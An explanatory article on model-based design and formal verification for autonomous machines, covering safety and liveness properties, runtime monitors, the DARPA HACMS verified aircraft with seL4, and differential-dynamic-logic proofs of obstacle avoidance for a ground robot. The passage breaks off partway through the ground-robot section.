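# Model-based design for autonomous systems: proving what a robot will not do

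## What model-based design is and what it means to prove a prohibition

Model-based design is a way of developing a control system around an executable mathematical model. Engineers describe a machine and its surroundings in equations and diagrams that a computer can run, develop the control software using that model, and then turn the result into the code that the finished machine uses. Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and makers of industrial equipment use this method, mostly for embedded software (software built into a physical product).

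An autonomous machine chooses its actions without a person approving each one, and nobody can list everything it will do. But engineers can sometimes prove, within the model, that the machine will never do some particular thing, such as drive into an obstacle or choose a manoeuvre that the rules forbid. A requirement that the machine never do something is called a prohibition. The proof's value depends on how well the model fits the real machine, and engineers can check part of that fit while the machine is running.

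### The four steps

A lift is a simple enough machine to show how the work goes.

Engineers begin by modelling the plant, which is the physical system under control and any surroundings the model describes. For a lift, the plant consists of the car, the cable, the motor, the brake, the doors and the weight of the passengers. Engineers can derive the model from physics or fit it to measurements from an existing lift, a method called system identification.

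Next they design the controller, the software that reads the sensors and commands the motor and the doors. The plant model lets them calculate how a controller will behave before they have a lift to test it on.

Then they simulate the two together. They can overload the car, jam a button or cut the power without risk to anyone. They can also wire the real control electronics to a simulated lift, which is called hardware-in-the-loop simulation.

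In the final step, deployment, a tool generates program code from the controller model and the engineers install it on the real lift. The controller rarely works as well there as it did in simulation, so they measure what went wrong, correct the model and repeat the process.

### Where the method came from

The method brought together two kinds of diagram. The first is the block diagram, which control engineers use for quantities that change continuously. It shows a system as boxes with signals running between them. The best-known tool for drawing and running block diagrams is Simulink, from MathWorks. *The Growth of MATLAB and The MathWorks over Two Decades* (Moler, 2006) dates its release to 1990.

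The other kind of diagram, the statechart, describes a system's decisions by showing which mode it is in and what event moves it to another. Its inventor, the computer scientist David Harel, began consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries after a meeting in late 1982, when the company was developing the Lavi fighter. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel recalls asking the avionics engineers what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button. They would find the relevant clause in a two-volume specification. When he asked whether that still held with a missile locked on a ground target, somebody would find a clause with a different answer, hundreds of pages away in the other volume. By the eighth or ninth question, even the air force, the customer, did not know the answer. Harel worried that a junior programmer would end up settling the matter by accident while writing some remote piece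 of code.

Harel insisted that every feature of the new notation have an exact meaning, so that a computer could run the diagram as it runs a program. By 1986 his company had a tool, Statemate, that could run the diagrams and generate code in Ada and C. Verification was not in fashion in the 1980s, Harel writes, and Statemate's users could at first analyse their models only by testing them, not by proving things about them. MathWorks later added a variant of Harel's notation to Simulink, under the name Stateflow, so a single model can now hold both the software's decisions and the motion of the plant. Engineers call a system that mixes the two a hybrid system. Proofs about hybrid systems need special methods, which the ground robot will illustrate.

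### Why a model reduces complexity

The simplest reason is that a model leaves things out, and how much detail it needs depends on the question. A model of the lift's doors can omit the paint, the wiring and the temperature of the bearings. It can also omit the stretch of the cable if the question is whether the doors open at the wrong time, but not if the question is whether the car stops level with the floor.

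Statecharts also let a designer divide a model into parts, in two ways. The first is hierarchy. The designer puts the states "waiting" and "travelling" inside a larger state, "in service", and draws a single arrow for the fire alarm out of the larger state instead of one from each smaller state. The second, which Harel calls orthogonality, is to place independent parts of the behaviour side by side. If a system has ten parts, each either on or off, a flat diagram needs 1,024 states, one for every combination, while a diagram with the parts side by side needs twenty.

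Hierarchy and orthogonality make the description shorter, but Harel points out that they add nothing to what the language can express, since one could always write out the flat diagram in full. The system still has 1,024 combinations, and anyone who wants to prove something about all of them has to deal with that number in some other way.

Engineers can analyse a model before they build the system. Often, just trying to write the model reveals a fault. Harel gives an example from the specification of a chemical plant, where three clauses in different places govern the same warning. Under the first, the system alerts the operator whenever a "hot" signal is sent. Under the second, it does so only above 60 degrees. The third combines a maximum temperature, an absent operator and an exception in a way that Harel, a trained logician, says he never managed to understand. A prose document can contain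 all three clauses, but a designer who has to draw one arrow for the warning must pick one condition.

### A different meaning of "model-based"

Roboticists use "model-based" to mean something else. In *Roland Siegwart on autonomous mobile robots*, Muehlhauser asked Siegwart, a professor of autonomous systems at ETH Zurich, why he expected model-based approaches to gain ground on behaviour-based ones. A behaviour-based robot responds fairly directly to its sensors, for example by stopping its wheels when its bumper touches something. Siegwart answered that to decide wisely, a robot has to anticipate the results of its actions, which it can only do with a model. His main example was simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot builds a map of a place while working out where it is on that map.

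A model in Siegwart's sense is on board the robot, which uses it to predict, while the model in model-based design is one that engineers use to design the system. A lift designed with an elaborate model may make no predictions, and a robot with an excellent map may run on handwritten software developed without a model of the plant. The difference matters for prohibitions because a robot's internal model usually gives only its best estimate of what will happen, whereas proving that something never happens requires a model that covers everything that could happen.

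The two senses overlap. One of Siegwart's reasons for favouring models concerns design, since engineers learn little from a failed experiment when the control software is a black box. Engineers also sometimes install a copy of their verified model on the machine, where software called a runtime monitor can compare what the machine senses and does with what the model allows.

### "Will not" and "will"

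The distinction between prohibitions and promises goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which deals with programs that run several processes at once. Lamport called a prohibition a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and a promise a liveness property, which states that something must happen. "The lift never moves with its door open" is a safety property, and "every call brings the lift eventually" is a liveness property. Lamport later explained that he was generalising two properties Robert Floyd had proved about ordinary programs in 1967: that a program can stop only with a correct result, and that it does stop. He needed broader properties because few programs with several processes are supposed to stop.

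Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. They treat one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the runs that are acceptable. Then:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has at least one continuation that lies in P.

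Any violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, such as when a lift moves with its door open, and nothing afterwards can undo it. By contrast, no finite observation can refute a liveness property. Someone who has waited an hour for the lift cannot show that it will never come.

"Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm. First-come-first-served is a safety property on this definition, because serving a later request before an earlier one happens at a definite moment. So is a deadline such as "the lift comes within two minutes", which is broken as soon as two minutes pass without a lift. "The lift comes eventually" is a liveness property. In practice engineers tend to want the deadline, because "eventually" allows any finite wait, however long.

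Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. If the lift must answer every call and never move with an open door, the first part is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. Separating them is useful because they need different proofs. A safety proof shows that each step preserves some condition, while a liveness proof usually needs a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of floors between the car and the caller.

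The liveness proof also needs an extra assumption. Lamport's safety proof allows runs in which only one of the two processes ever takes a step. Those runs don't violate the safety property, but he has to exclude them to prove liveness. A prohibition can therefore often be proved without assuming that the parts of the system keep working, an assumption that a promise requires.

### What a monitor can enforce

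Even if nobody has proved anything about the controller, perhaps because it is too complicated, engineers can add a monitor that checks each step before the controller takes it and halts the system if the step would break a rule. Which rules can such a monitor enforce?

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor that can only watch a system and halt it can enforce only safety properties. In computer security, firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far and the next step, but no information about the future or about other runs that might have happened. It must therefore judge each run by itself. It must stop any run whose beginning is already unacceptable, since the system might end there, before later steps could make the run acceptable. Whenever it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.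 A rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

Schneider gives a ban on information flow as an example of a rule that fails the test. Whether a secret has leaked depends on what the system would have done if the secret had been different, and no record of a single run contains that. Availability also fails if it means that nobody waits forever, because anyone still waiting might yet get a turn.

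This is the main reason it is easier to guarantee what a robot will not do than what it will do. A monitor can stop a machine from acting but cannot make it achieve anything. The monitor does not depend on how the controller works, so the controller may be enormous, badly written or produced by machine learning, as long as the monitor can examine and block each step. Several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so engineers can break a complicated prohibition into simple ones.

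Schneider shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and adds that they cannot enforce all of them. This second limit matters more for machines than for computers. His example is a safety property that forbids any user from waiting longer than a set number of seconds. The monitor cannot stop time, so it cannot prevent the breach. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

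Schneider saw no impediment to using these mechanisms in safety-critical systems. That seems right for steps that a monitor can block. But a vehicle at speed keeps moving after its power is cut, and may still hit an obstacle. A monitor for a moving machine therefore has to intervene while a safe stop is still possible. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its monitor has to hand control to a fallback, a simple verified controller that flies a safe manoeuvre. In theory, a monitor that can insert its own actions is also more powerful than one that can only halt the system, and can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

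### The machine that never moves

An easy way to satisfy the prohibition on the lift is to leave it on the ground floor with the door shut. The car will then never move with an open door, and it won't exceed its speed limit or travel overloaded either.

Schneider notes that forbidding more behaviour never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the original one. The strictest such rule permits nothing at all. In his commercial example, once a customer has paid, the seller's system must do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can still take the money and shut down, because halting doesn't break it. A monitor cannot enforce the stronger requirement that payment guarantee service.

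A machine that stands still satisfies most of the prohibitions that engineers want to prove about moving machines, so a proof of one gives no evidence by itself that the machine is useful. There are exceptions, since a lift that never moves breaks a two-minute deadline and a car parked on a level crossing is unsafe. Engineers have to specify usefulness separately, as a liveness property, a deadline or a measured standard of performance. They also have to check how much useful behaviour the prohibition prevents. An owner will switch off a monitor that stops a delivery robot every ten metres, even if it is correct.

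### Proving it for a lift door

Suppose two small controllers share control of the lift. The door controller waits until it reads that the car is still and then opens the door. The drive controller waits until it reads that the door is closed and then starts the car. Each rule looks sensible, and the lift might run for months without trouble.

Model checking finds the fault by automatically exploring every state the model can reach. The model checker starts with the door closed and the car still, takes every possible step, and records each new state. It repeats this from each new state until no more appear. If it reaches a forbidden state, it returns the steps that led there, which are called a counterexample. In the lift's counterexample, the door controller reads that the car is still, and then the drive controller reads that the door is closed. Both readings are correct when taken, but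 the door then opens and the car starts.

A test would expose this only if the two readings fell within the same instant. Lamport made the same complaint about testing programs with several processes, because there are far too many possible orderings to try them all. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), likewise holds that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that an autonomous robot is correct.

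The repair is to add a single electronic key. A controller may take the key only when it is free. The door controller opens the door only while it has the key, and gives the key back only once the door is closed. The drive controller starts the car only while it has the key, and gives it back only once the car is still. There are now twelve conceivable combinations of key, door and car, and the model checker reaches five of them:

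| Key | Door | Car | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Closed | Still | Either controller takes the key |
| Door controller | Closed | Still | Door opens, or key goes back |
| Door controller | Open | Still | Door closes |
| Drive controller | Closed | Still | Car starts, or key goes back |
| Drive controller | Closed | Moving | Car stops |

None of the five has the door open and the car moving, so the prohibition holds in the model.

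Theorem proving reaches the same conclusion by a logical argument, and a computer checks each step. The usual tool is an invariant, a condition that always holds because the initial state satisfies it and any step the system takes from a state that satisfies it leads to another such state. Lamport requires checking both parts.

The prohibition itself is too weak to serve as the invariant, even though it holds at the start. In a state where the door is closed, the car is moving and the *door* controller has the key, the prohibition is true because the door is closed. One step later the door controller opens the door, and the prohibition is false. The lift can never reach such a state, but the prohibition alone does not rule it out, so the proof fails.

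The solution is to prove a stronger condition, that the door is open only if the door controller has the key, and the car is moving only if the drive controller has it. The condition holds at the start because the door is closed and the car is still. A controller can take the key only when it is free, and the condition implies that the door is then closed and the car is still. The door controller must have the key to open the door, and the drive controller must have it to start the car. The door controller gives the key back only after closing the door, and the drive controller only after stopping the car. Every step therefore preserves the condition, and since the two controllers cannot both have the key, the door is never open while the car is moving. Lamport uses the same method in his own example, a buffer that must never overflow or run below empty. He proves stronger statements about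 the number of messages at each point in the program, and the result follows from them.

Finding the stronger condition takes thought, and a failed attempt does not show that the prohibition is false. Model checking is automatic and gives a counterexample when it finds a violation, but large systems can have too many states to check. A building with twenty floors has twenty landing doors, which can be open or closed in over a million combinations, and each further floor doubles the number. Researchers call this state-space explosion. The argument about the key covers any number of floors at once, provided that all the doors share the door controller's key.

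Roboticists have mostly preferred model checking, the automatic method. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers published from 2007 to 2024 and found model checking in 130, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Some papers are counted more than once because 31 combined several approaches. Theorem proving has recently become more common, and Azaiez and colleagues suggest that state-space explosion may be the reason. These publication counts do not measure how well each method prevents accidents.

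### If the world fits the model

The proof for the lift relied on several unproved assumptions. Taking the key has to be an indivisible step. If a controller checks that the key is free and then takes it in a separate step, the original fault returns. The drive controller has to be the only thing that can start the motor. The door sensor has to report correctly, and the code in the lift has to do what the model does.

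Suppose also that the model counts the car as "moving" exactly when the motor has power. If the brake is worn and several people step in, the car may sink with its door open and its motor off. The model would count the car as still, so somebody could lose a foot even though the proof contains no mistake.

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification and the model are the right ones. The lift passed verification, but "motor has power" was the wrong definition of "moving", and further proofs from that definition would not have revealed the mistake. Schneider describes the same problem with a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, and the designers of a large system may have forgotten some.

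No one can prove that a formal statement captures what people meant by an informal one. Schneider advises deriving consequences from the formal version, or running it through scenarios, and looking for anything that conflicts with the intention. Writing the formal version can also expose problems in the informal one. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, killing two people. Afterward, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight crew manual's account of the braking system into a formal diagram, which helped him identify ambiguities and gaps in the manual.

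Every proof of a prohibition is therefore conditional: *if the world fits the model, the bad event does not occur*. When the condition fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the machine. An engineer can write the conditions for a lift on a page. Doing so is much harder for a robot among people, traffic or weather, and Azaiez and colleagues list the difficulty of modelling a changing environment among the main obstacles to using these methods on robots.

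Engineers can make the condition easier to meet by assuming less. Instead of a brake with one exact strength, the model can allow any brake above some minimum. The proof then covers all of them, but the controller has to be more cautious. Engineers can also require another component to guarantee an assumption, an arrangement called a contract, which the design of an unmanned aircraft will illustrate in detail. They can try to check the remaining assumptions during operation with a runtime monitor, but it may detect a broken assumption too late. If the only sign of a weak brake is that the lift car fails to slow when the controller applies it, the monitor will detect the fault during the emergency the brake was meant to handle. The lift therefore has to test its brake earlier, while the car is empty.

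## Unmanned aircraft built from an architecture model

An unmanned aircraft runs separate programs for its radio, camera, navigation and motors, often from different suppliers. Together, these programs have far too many states for a model checker to explore. To prove that the whole aircraft will never do something prohibited, engineers need to reason about each program separately and then combine the results.

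The US defence research agency DARPA funded a large trial of this approach, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains its premise that software developed with mathematical proofs could be much harder to break into than ordinary software. One team worked on two aircraft. The first was the SMACCMcopter, a research quadcopter the team built from commercial parts. The second was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. The programme assumed that an attacker had read all the source code and design documents but could not touch the aircraft, and that the hardware worked correctly.

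### What the aircraft must not do

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) begin *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by acknowledging that an authorised operator of a military aircraft may order anything, including a crash, so the software cannot treat a destructive order as an attack. They also acknowledge that nobody can stop an attacker from jamming a radio. They therefore could not promise that every command would arrive, but they could require the aircraft to reject any unauthorised command.

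The team proved one safety property and one liveness property for the quadcopter. The safety property is that the aircraft drops every message that is malformed or fails authentication (the check that a message comes from the ground station). The liveness property is that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the aircraft. Jamming can stop messages from arriving, so the liveness property covers only those that do.

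### A model of the connections

The team described each aircraft in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, or AADL. An AADL model lists the hardware (processors, memories and data buses), the programs that run on it, the data each program accepts and produces, and the connections between programs. It also records how often each program runs and how long each run may take.

The model leaves out how the programs work internally, which engineers specify or program separately for each component. The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++, but the team needed to model only five components for the proof described below.

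Much of the security argument depends on connections that are absent from the model. For example, if the model has no connection from the camera to the motors, no data may pass directly from one to the other.

### Three components and their contracts

A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees while those assumptions hold. For example, a simplified aircraft has three components in a row, and no unauthenticated command must reach the motors.

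| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Nothing, since anyone can transmit | Every message it passes on is at most 256 bytes long |
| Command checker | Messages are at most 256 bytes long, and only the ground station has the secret key | Every command it passes on is authentic |
| Flight controller | Commands on its input are authentic | It sends the motors no outside command except those from its input |

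The flight controller also adjusts the motors by itself to keep the aircraft level. Its guarantee concerns only commands from outside.

Suppose a command reaches the motors. The flight controller's guarantee implies that the command came through the controller's input. The architecture model has only one connection to that input, and it starts at the checker, so the checker must have passed the command on. The checker's guarantee applies because the radio keeps messages short enough and the key is secret, so the command is authentic. The same argument covers every command, so no unauthenticated command reaches the motors.

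In symbols, let M(c) mean that command c reaches the motors, F(c) that it arrives at the flight controller, K(c) that the checker passed it on, and A(c) that it is authentic. Then:

- M(c) ⇒ F(c), by the flight controller's contract
- F(c) ⇒ K(c), by the architecture
- K(c) ⇒ A(c), by the checker's contract, given the radio's guarantee and the secret key

Together these give M(c) ⇒ A(c).

The argument does not depend on how any component works internally. With this approach, called compositional verification, engineers do not have to analyze every combination of the three programs' internal states. They can complete the argument before anyone has written the checker, then give the checker's contract to a supplier as its specification. They would also discover the mismatch at this stage if the radio guaranteed 512 bytes instead of 256.

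A tool called AGREE did this work on the real aircraft. It turns the model and its contracts into model-checking problems and returns either a proof or a counterexample. Engineers can repeat the process inside a component by dividing it into smaller parts and deriving its contract from theirs. At the lowest level, they have to use model checking or testing to show that the actual code meets its contract, so a proof about the whole aircraft can rest partly on tests.

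Adding a hand-held transmitter with its own connection to the flight controller would let someone on the ground take over in an emergency. The guarantees of the radio and the checker would still hold, but the second implication would fail because a command could reach the flight controller without passing the checker.

Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the air team's final report, describes this fault in an early model of the quadcopter. A second tool, Resolute, traces the connections in the model and builds an argument that every command passes through decryption. When the team added a safety controller that could bypass decryption, Resolute reported which claim had failed. Resolute can also rebuild its argument after the model changes, which will matter for planetary rovers. During demonstration flights, the quadcopter carried a hobby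 radio linked directly to its flight computer as a safety measure, so on those flights the prohibition could have covered only commands sent over the ground-station link.

### The helicopter's proof

The Little Bird needed a finer rule because several ground stations with different rights can communicate with it at once. A NATO protocol gives each station a level from 1 to 5. A station at level 3 may operate the camera, and one at level 4 or 5 may direct the flight. AGREE proved that the component that handles flight commands never receives a navigation command while the current level is below 4.

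Not every property passed. The team expected that the helicopter could enter its manual waypoint mode only while the level was 4 or 5. AGREE found a counterexample:

1. A station at level 4 sends the command to change mode.
2. The helicopter begins to change mode.
3. The station gives up control, and the level falls to 0.
4. The helicopter finishes changing mode at level 0.

As with the lift door, a condition that was true when a controller checked it was no longer true when the controller acted. Here the sequence is probably harmless. Rockwell Collins suggests that the property was badly worded, since the relevant level is the one the station had when its message arrived. The failed proof was still useful because the engineers had to decide what they had meant.

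Another counterexample came from a flaw in the model. In the model, a later message overwrote an uploaded route, whereas the real software keeps messages in a queue. The engineers had no good way to model the queue in AGREE.

They also assumed that programs never interrupt one another, which Rockwell Collins acknowledges is false. It argues that the programs run too briefly for interruptions to affect the results. In the model, the component that handles flight commands runs every 100 milliseconds and takes at most 50 microseconds. The argument is sensible, but it is not part of the proof. The contracts also left out the list that determines which station may hold which level, so AGREE showed that the software respects the current level, but not that the right station had been given it.

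### What the seL4 kernel adds

The three-component argument depends on commands reaching the flight controller only through the modelled connection, which may not hold on an ordinary computer. Suppose the camera program runs on the same processor as the checker and has a bug that lets an attacker write anywhere in memory. The attacker could replace the secret key with another one, and the checker would then accept forged commands. This could happen even if the checker's code were perfect, because its contract depends on a key that only the ground station has. Proofs about the individual programs therefore cannot be combined unless something isolates the programs from each other.

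The team demonstrated this in April 2017. Attackers who controlled the camera software on an unprotected quadcopter replaced its keys, took over the aircraft and landed it in "hostile territory". On the verified version, they could not reach the keys. They crashed the camera's operating system, but the rest of the aircraft kept working, and the operator restarted the camera from the ground within seconds.

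The difference was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the processor. seL4 gives each program its own region of memory and lets programs communicate only where they have explicit permission. A tool called Trusted Build sets those permissions from the AADL model, so the running system should have the connections in the model and no others.

seL4's developers used a theorem prover to show that its code does what its specification requires, and that a suitably configured kernel keeps programs separate. The proof still needs suitable hardware. Boeing had to replace the helicopter's old mission processor because it lacked features that seL4 uses to isolate memory.

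How much was proved also depended on the processor. The team completed the proof down to the C code for ARM processors, which the quadcopter's mission computer used. The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor. For Intel's 64-bit processors, the proof connecting the kernel's design to its C code still had gaps when Rockwell Collins published its report.

Neither aircraft used seL4 on its flight computer. The quadcopter's flight chip had no hardware memory protection, so the team relied on Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. The helicopter kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer separated the flight computer from the outside world.

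### The security assessment

DARPA had professional penetration testers, known as the Red Team, attack the aircraft before the work began and after each phase. The testers had the source code and design documents, and they usually had six weeks. At the start, they took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter's software within an hour.

After the first phase, the Red Team could not break into the quadcopter by radio. For a harder test of both aircraft in the second phase, the testers received full administrator rights over the partition that contained the unverified software and had to break out of it. They destroyed the quadcopter's vision program during a flight but could not disturb the flight. By the end of the programme they had found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, and in their final report they called the vehicles "resilient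 against most forms of attack".

Comparing the same aircraft before and after the redesign provides useful evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted radio commands, which any competent redesign would have fixed. The test from inside the partition is more informative because it targeted the separation covered by the seL4 proof. But nobody ran the same test on a carefully built system without proofs, and six weeks without a break-in does not show that a break-in is impossible.

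Fisher and colleagues also describe a case that allows a cleaner comparison. John Regehr's group tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. Despite using about six years of processor time, the group found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that it had found in every other compiler. This result is consistent with proofs removing bugs only from the code they cover.

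### What it cost and what it left out

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Designing and writing it took two person-years and proving it correct took eleven more, according to Fisher and colleagues, with a further nine spent on better proof tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. But other projects can reuse the kernel, and both aircraft did. Boeing's own engineers rebuilt the helicopter software with some help from the researchers, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

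Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify everything. It is cheaper to verify the parts that contain the damage when other parts fail. On the two aircraft, the unverified parts included:

- most of Trusted Build, the tool that turned the model into a working system
- the compiler that translates Ivory into C, for which a proof was still in progress
- about 2,500 automatic checks for errors such as arithmetic overflow in the quadcopter's software, which nobody had proved would never fail
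- the innermost control loop of the helicopter, which remained in its original C
- the drivers, the programs that operate devices such as radios

Device drivers caused more delay than anything else. One communication driver on the quadcopter failed to clear an interrupt, a signal a device sends to get the processor to respond. The signal kept repeating and eventually made the aircraft fail. Proving a driver correct requires an accurate model of the device, and manufacturers rarely provide one. The team found errors even in the ordinary data sheets.

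### How aviation standards credit models and proofs

Aviation regulators assess airborne software mainly against the DO-178C standard, which lists the evidence a developer must produce. Two supplements from 2011 explain how models and proofs can count as evidence.

DO-331 distinguishes a specification model, which sets out what the software must do, from a design model, which sets out how. Developers can earn credit for some of the required checks by simulating a model instead of reviewing documents.

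DO-333 covers formal methods, such as model checking and theorem proving. A proof can replace some reviews and tests if the method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true. The developer must also justify every assumption, so a false one like the assumption about interruptions would need a written defence. Developers must still run tests on the target computer, because a proof about code cannot show that the computer behaves as expected.

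Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) fits the HACMS method into this process by treating the AADL model as a design model and the contracts as formal properties. The HACMS flights did not test this approach. The Little Bird flew under an experimental licence with a safety pilot who could override the software. Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers could spend some of their existing certification budget on proofs, and perhaps save money, but they give no example of an aircraft where this happened.

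### What followed

The US defence act named after John McCain directed the Department of Defense to study HACMS methods, as Fisher recounts in *Formal Methods at Scale*. DARPA also funded a successor, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering. Cofer (2022) writes in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* that it was meant to make the HACMS approach repeatable, scalable and more incremental. HACMS engineers had to decide for themselves where to put a command checker, whereas the successor's tools can alter an AADL model to meet a security requirement, generate new components from formal specifications, and check the resulting design again. Cofer's team tried the tools on software for unmanned vehicles and then began applying them to a military helicopter's mission computer, as he reports in *Briefcase Full of Proofs*.

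In 2023 DARPA announced another programme, PROVERS, which aims to let ordinary software engineers keep proofs up to date as they change their code. Much of the proof work in HACMS needed specialists, so the main practical question it left unanswered is whether ordinary engineers can maintain proofs with little effort.

### A modelling language for robots

An AADL model describes how a robot's programs connect but leaves out most of their decision logic. RoboChart, a language developed at the University of York, describes that logic using state machines much like Harel's statecharts, with additions for robots. A designer lists what the robot's hardware can do and detect, such as "move" or "obstacle seen", and then draws the modes and transitions that use them. The language also has clocks and deadlines, so a designer can require the robot to respond to an obstacle within a set time.

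Each RoboChart diagram has an exact mathematical meaning, and RoboChart's tools can translate it for a model checker. A designer could check, for instance, that the robot never issues "move" between seeing an obstacle and finishing a turn. Because "move" is only a name in this model, the checker can show when the software gives the order but not how far the robot will roll afterwards.

### Messages are not motion

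AADL has the same limit, which leads to the objection that the HACMS proofs are about messages, while most people concerned about an unmanned helicopter worry about what it might hit. An authorised operator can still fly it into a hill, and the proof that every command was authentic would still hold.

The objection is correct about what the proofs cover. The Little Bird's software must detect whether the helicopter is on the ground, because it uses weaker control settings there. In Boeing's simulator, the helicopter lost control when the software falsely detected a landing in mid-air. A contract can record the flight controller's assumption that this detection is correct, but somebody still has to show that the sensors and the calculation make it so.

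Even so, architecture proofs can help prevent collisions, because they can protect a component that limits where the aircraft goes. The Little Bird received a geofence, a monitor that keeps it inside a rectangle on the map. The geofence rejects any uploaded route that leaves the rectangle. During flight, it checks position and velocity, and commands the helicopter to loiter inside if it is about to cross the boundary. For the final demonstration, Boeing altered the camera software to send the helicopter towards a false target outside the fence, and the geofence stopped it. The team did not have to verify the camera software, as long as it could not switch off or bypass the geofence.

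The geofence still needs a correct position, and it has to act while the helicopter has room to turn. The room it needs depends on speed, wind and how sharply the helicopter can turn, which a model of messages does not include. Proving that a machine will stop or turn in time requires equations for its motion, as the next case, a ground robot, shows.

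## A ground robot that must not drive into an obstacle

A robot keeps rolling after it starts to brake, and the distance depends on its speed and its brakes. To prove that it will never hit an obstacle, engineers have to model it as a hybrid system.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) presents such models for a wheeled robot that drives forwards along curves. They are based on the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known obstacle-avoidance method. The algorithm considers the combinations of speed and turning rate that the robot can reach within a short time. It discards those from which the robot could not stop before an obstacle, then picks the remaining one that best serves the robot's goal. Mitsch and colleagues left this final choice out of their models and proved that all the remaining combinations are safe,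 so the result holds whichever one the robot chooses.

### How much room the robot needs

Suppose the robot is moving at speed v straight towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at b. Its controller makes a new decision after at most ε seconds, the control period, and cannot react in between.

Before the controller accelerates, it has to allow for the worst case, in which the robot accelerates fully for the whole period and then brakes to a halt. Take a robot moving at 1 m/s, with A and b both 1 m/s² and a control period of 0.1 s:

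- During the period it travels εv + Aε²/2 = 0.105 m.
- Its speed is then v + Aε = 1.1 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes (v + Aε)²/(2b) = 0.605 m.

The robot therefore needs more than 0.71 m. Multiplying out the square and collecting the terms gives the condition that Mitsch and colleagues use:

distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term, 0.5 m here, is the braking distance from the current speed. The remaining 0.21 m is the extra room needed to accelerate for one more period. The controller may accelerate only when the condition holds for every obstacle. It may always brake, and a stopped robot may stay where it is.

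An engineer can use the formula to compare designs. Halving the control period reduces the margin from 0.71 m to about 0.60 m, while doubling the strength of the brakes reduces it to 0.41 m. The formula also gives a speed limit for a given clearance. For a robot with the same motor and brakes but a control period of 0.05 s, Mitsch and colleagues calculate a limit of 1.48 m/s in a corridor with 1.25 m of clearance, and 0.61 m/s in a doorway with 0.25 m.

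### The robot as a program

The calculation above is only an argument on paper about one manoeuvre. To prove that no sequence of manoeuvres ends in a collision, Mitsch and colleagues wrote the robot in differential dynamic logic, or dL, a language for stating and proving facts about hybrid systems. Its programs look like ordinary ones, except that they can contain differential equations, which describe how quantities such as position and speed change over time. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists the building blocks:

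| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Set x to the value e |
| `?Q` | Continue only if Q is true |
| `x′ = f & Q` | Let x change at the rate f for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| `α; β` | Run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β |
| `α*` | Run α any number of times |

A simplified version of the robot, moving in a straight line at distance d from an obstacle, has two parts:

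- Controller: `a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)`
- Motion: `t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}`

The controller can brake, stay stopped if it has already stopped, or accelerate if the distance condition, abbreviated to "safe", holds. The robot then moves for at most ε seconds. The whole program is `(controller; motion)*`, which repeats these two parts indefinitely. It does not specify which permitted option the controller takes, so a proof has to cover them all.

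The prohibition is then the formula `start → [robot] d > 0`. The square brackets mean "after every run of", so the formula means that if the robot starts in an acceptable state, every run ends clear of the obstacle. A run may end at any moment, even halfway through a movement, so the formula covers the whole journey. Angle brackets, as in `⟨robot⟩`, mean "after at least one run of" and are used to state that the robot can do something.

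A model checker that lists states one by one, as in the lift example, would never finish here, because distance and speed can take infinitely many values. The formula also leaves A, b and ε as symbols, so one proof covers every robot with a working brake.

### The invariant and its three obligations

As with the lift door, the prohibition itself is too weak to serve as the invariant. A robot one centimetre from a wall and moving at 1 m/s satisfies d > 0, but is about to crash. Mitsch and colleagues used a stronger condition, that the robot always has room to brake:

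d > v²/(2b)

To prove a property of a repeating program, dL requires three smaller proofs.

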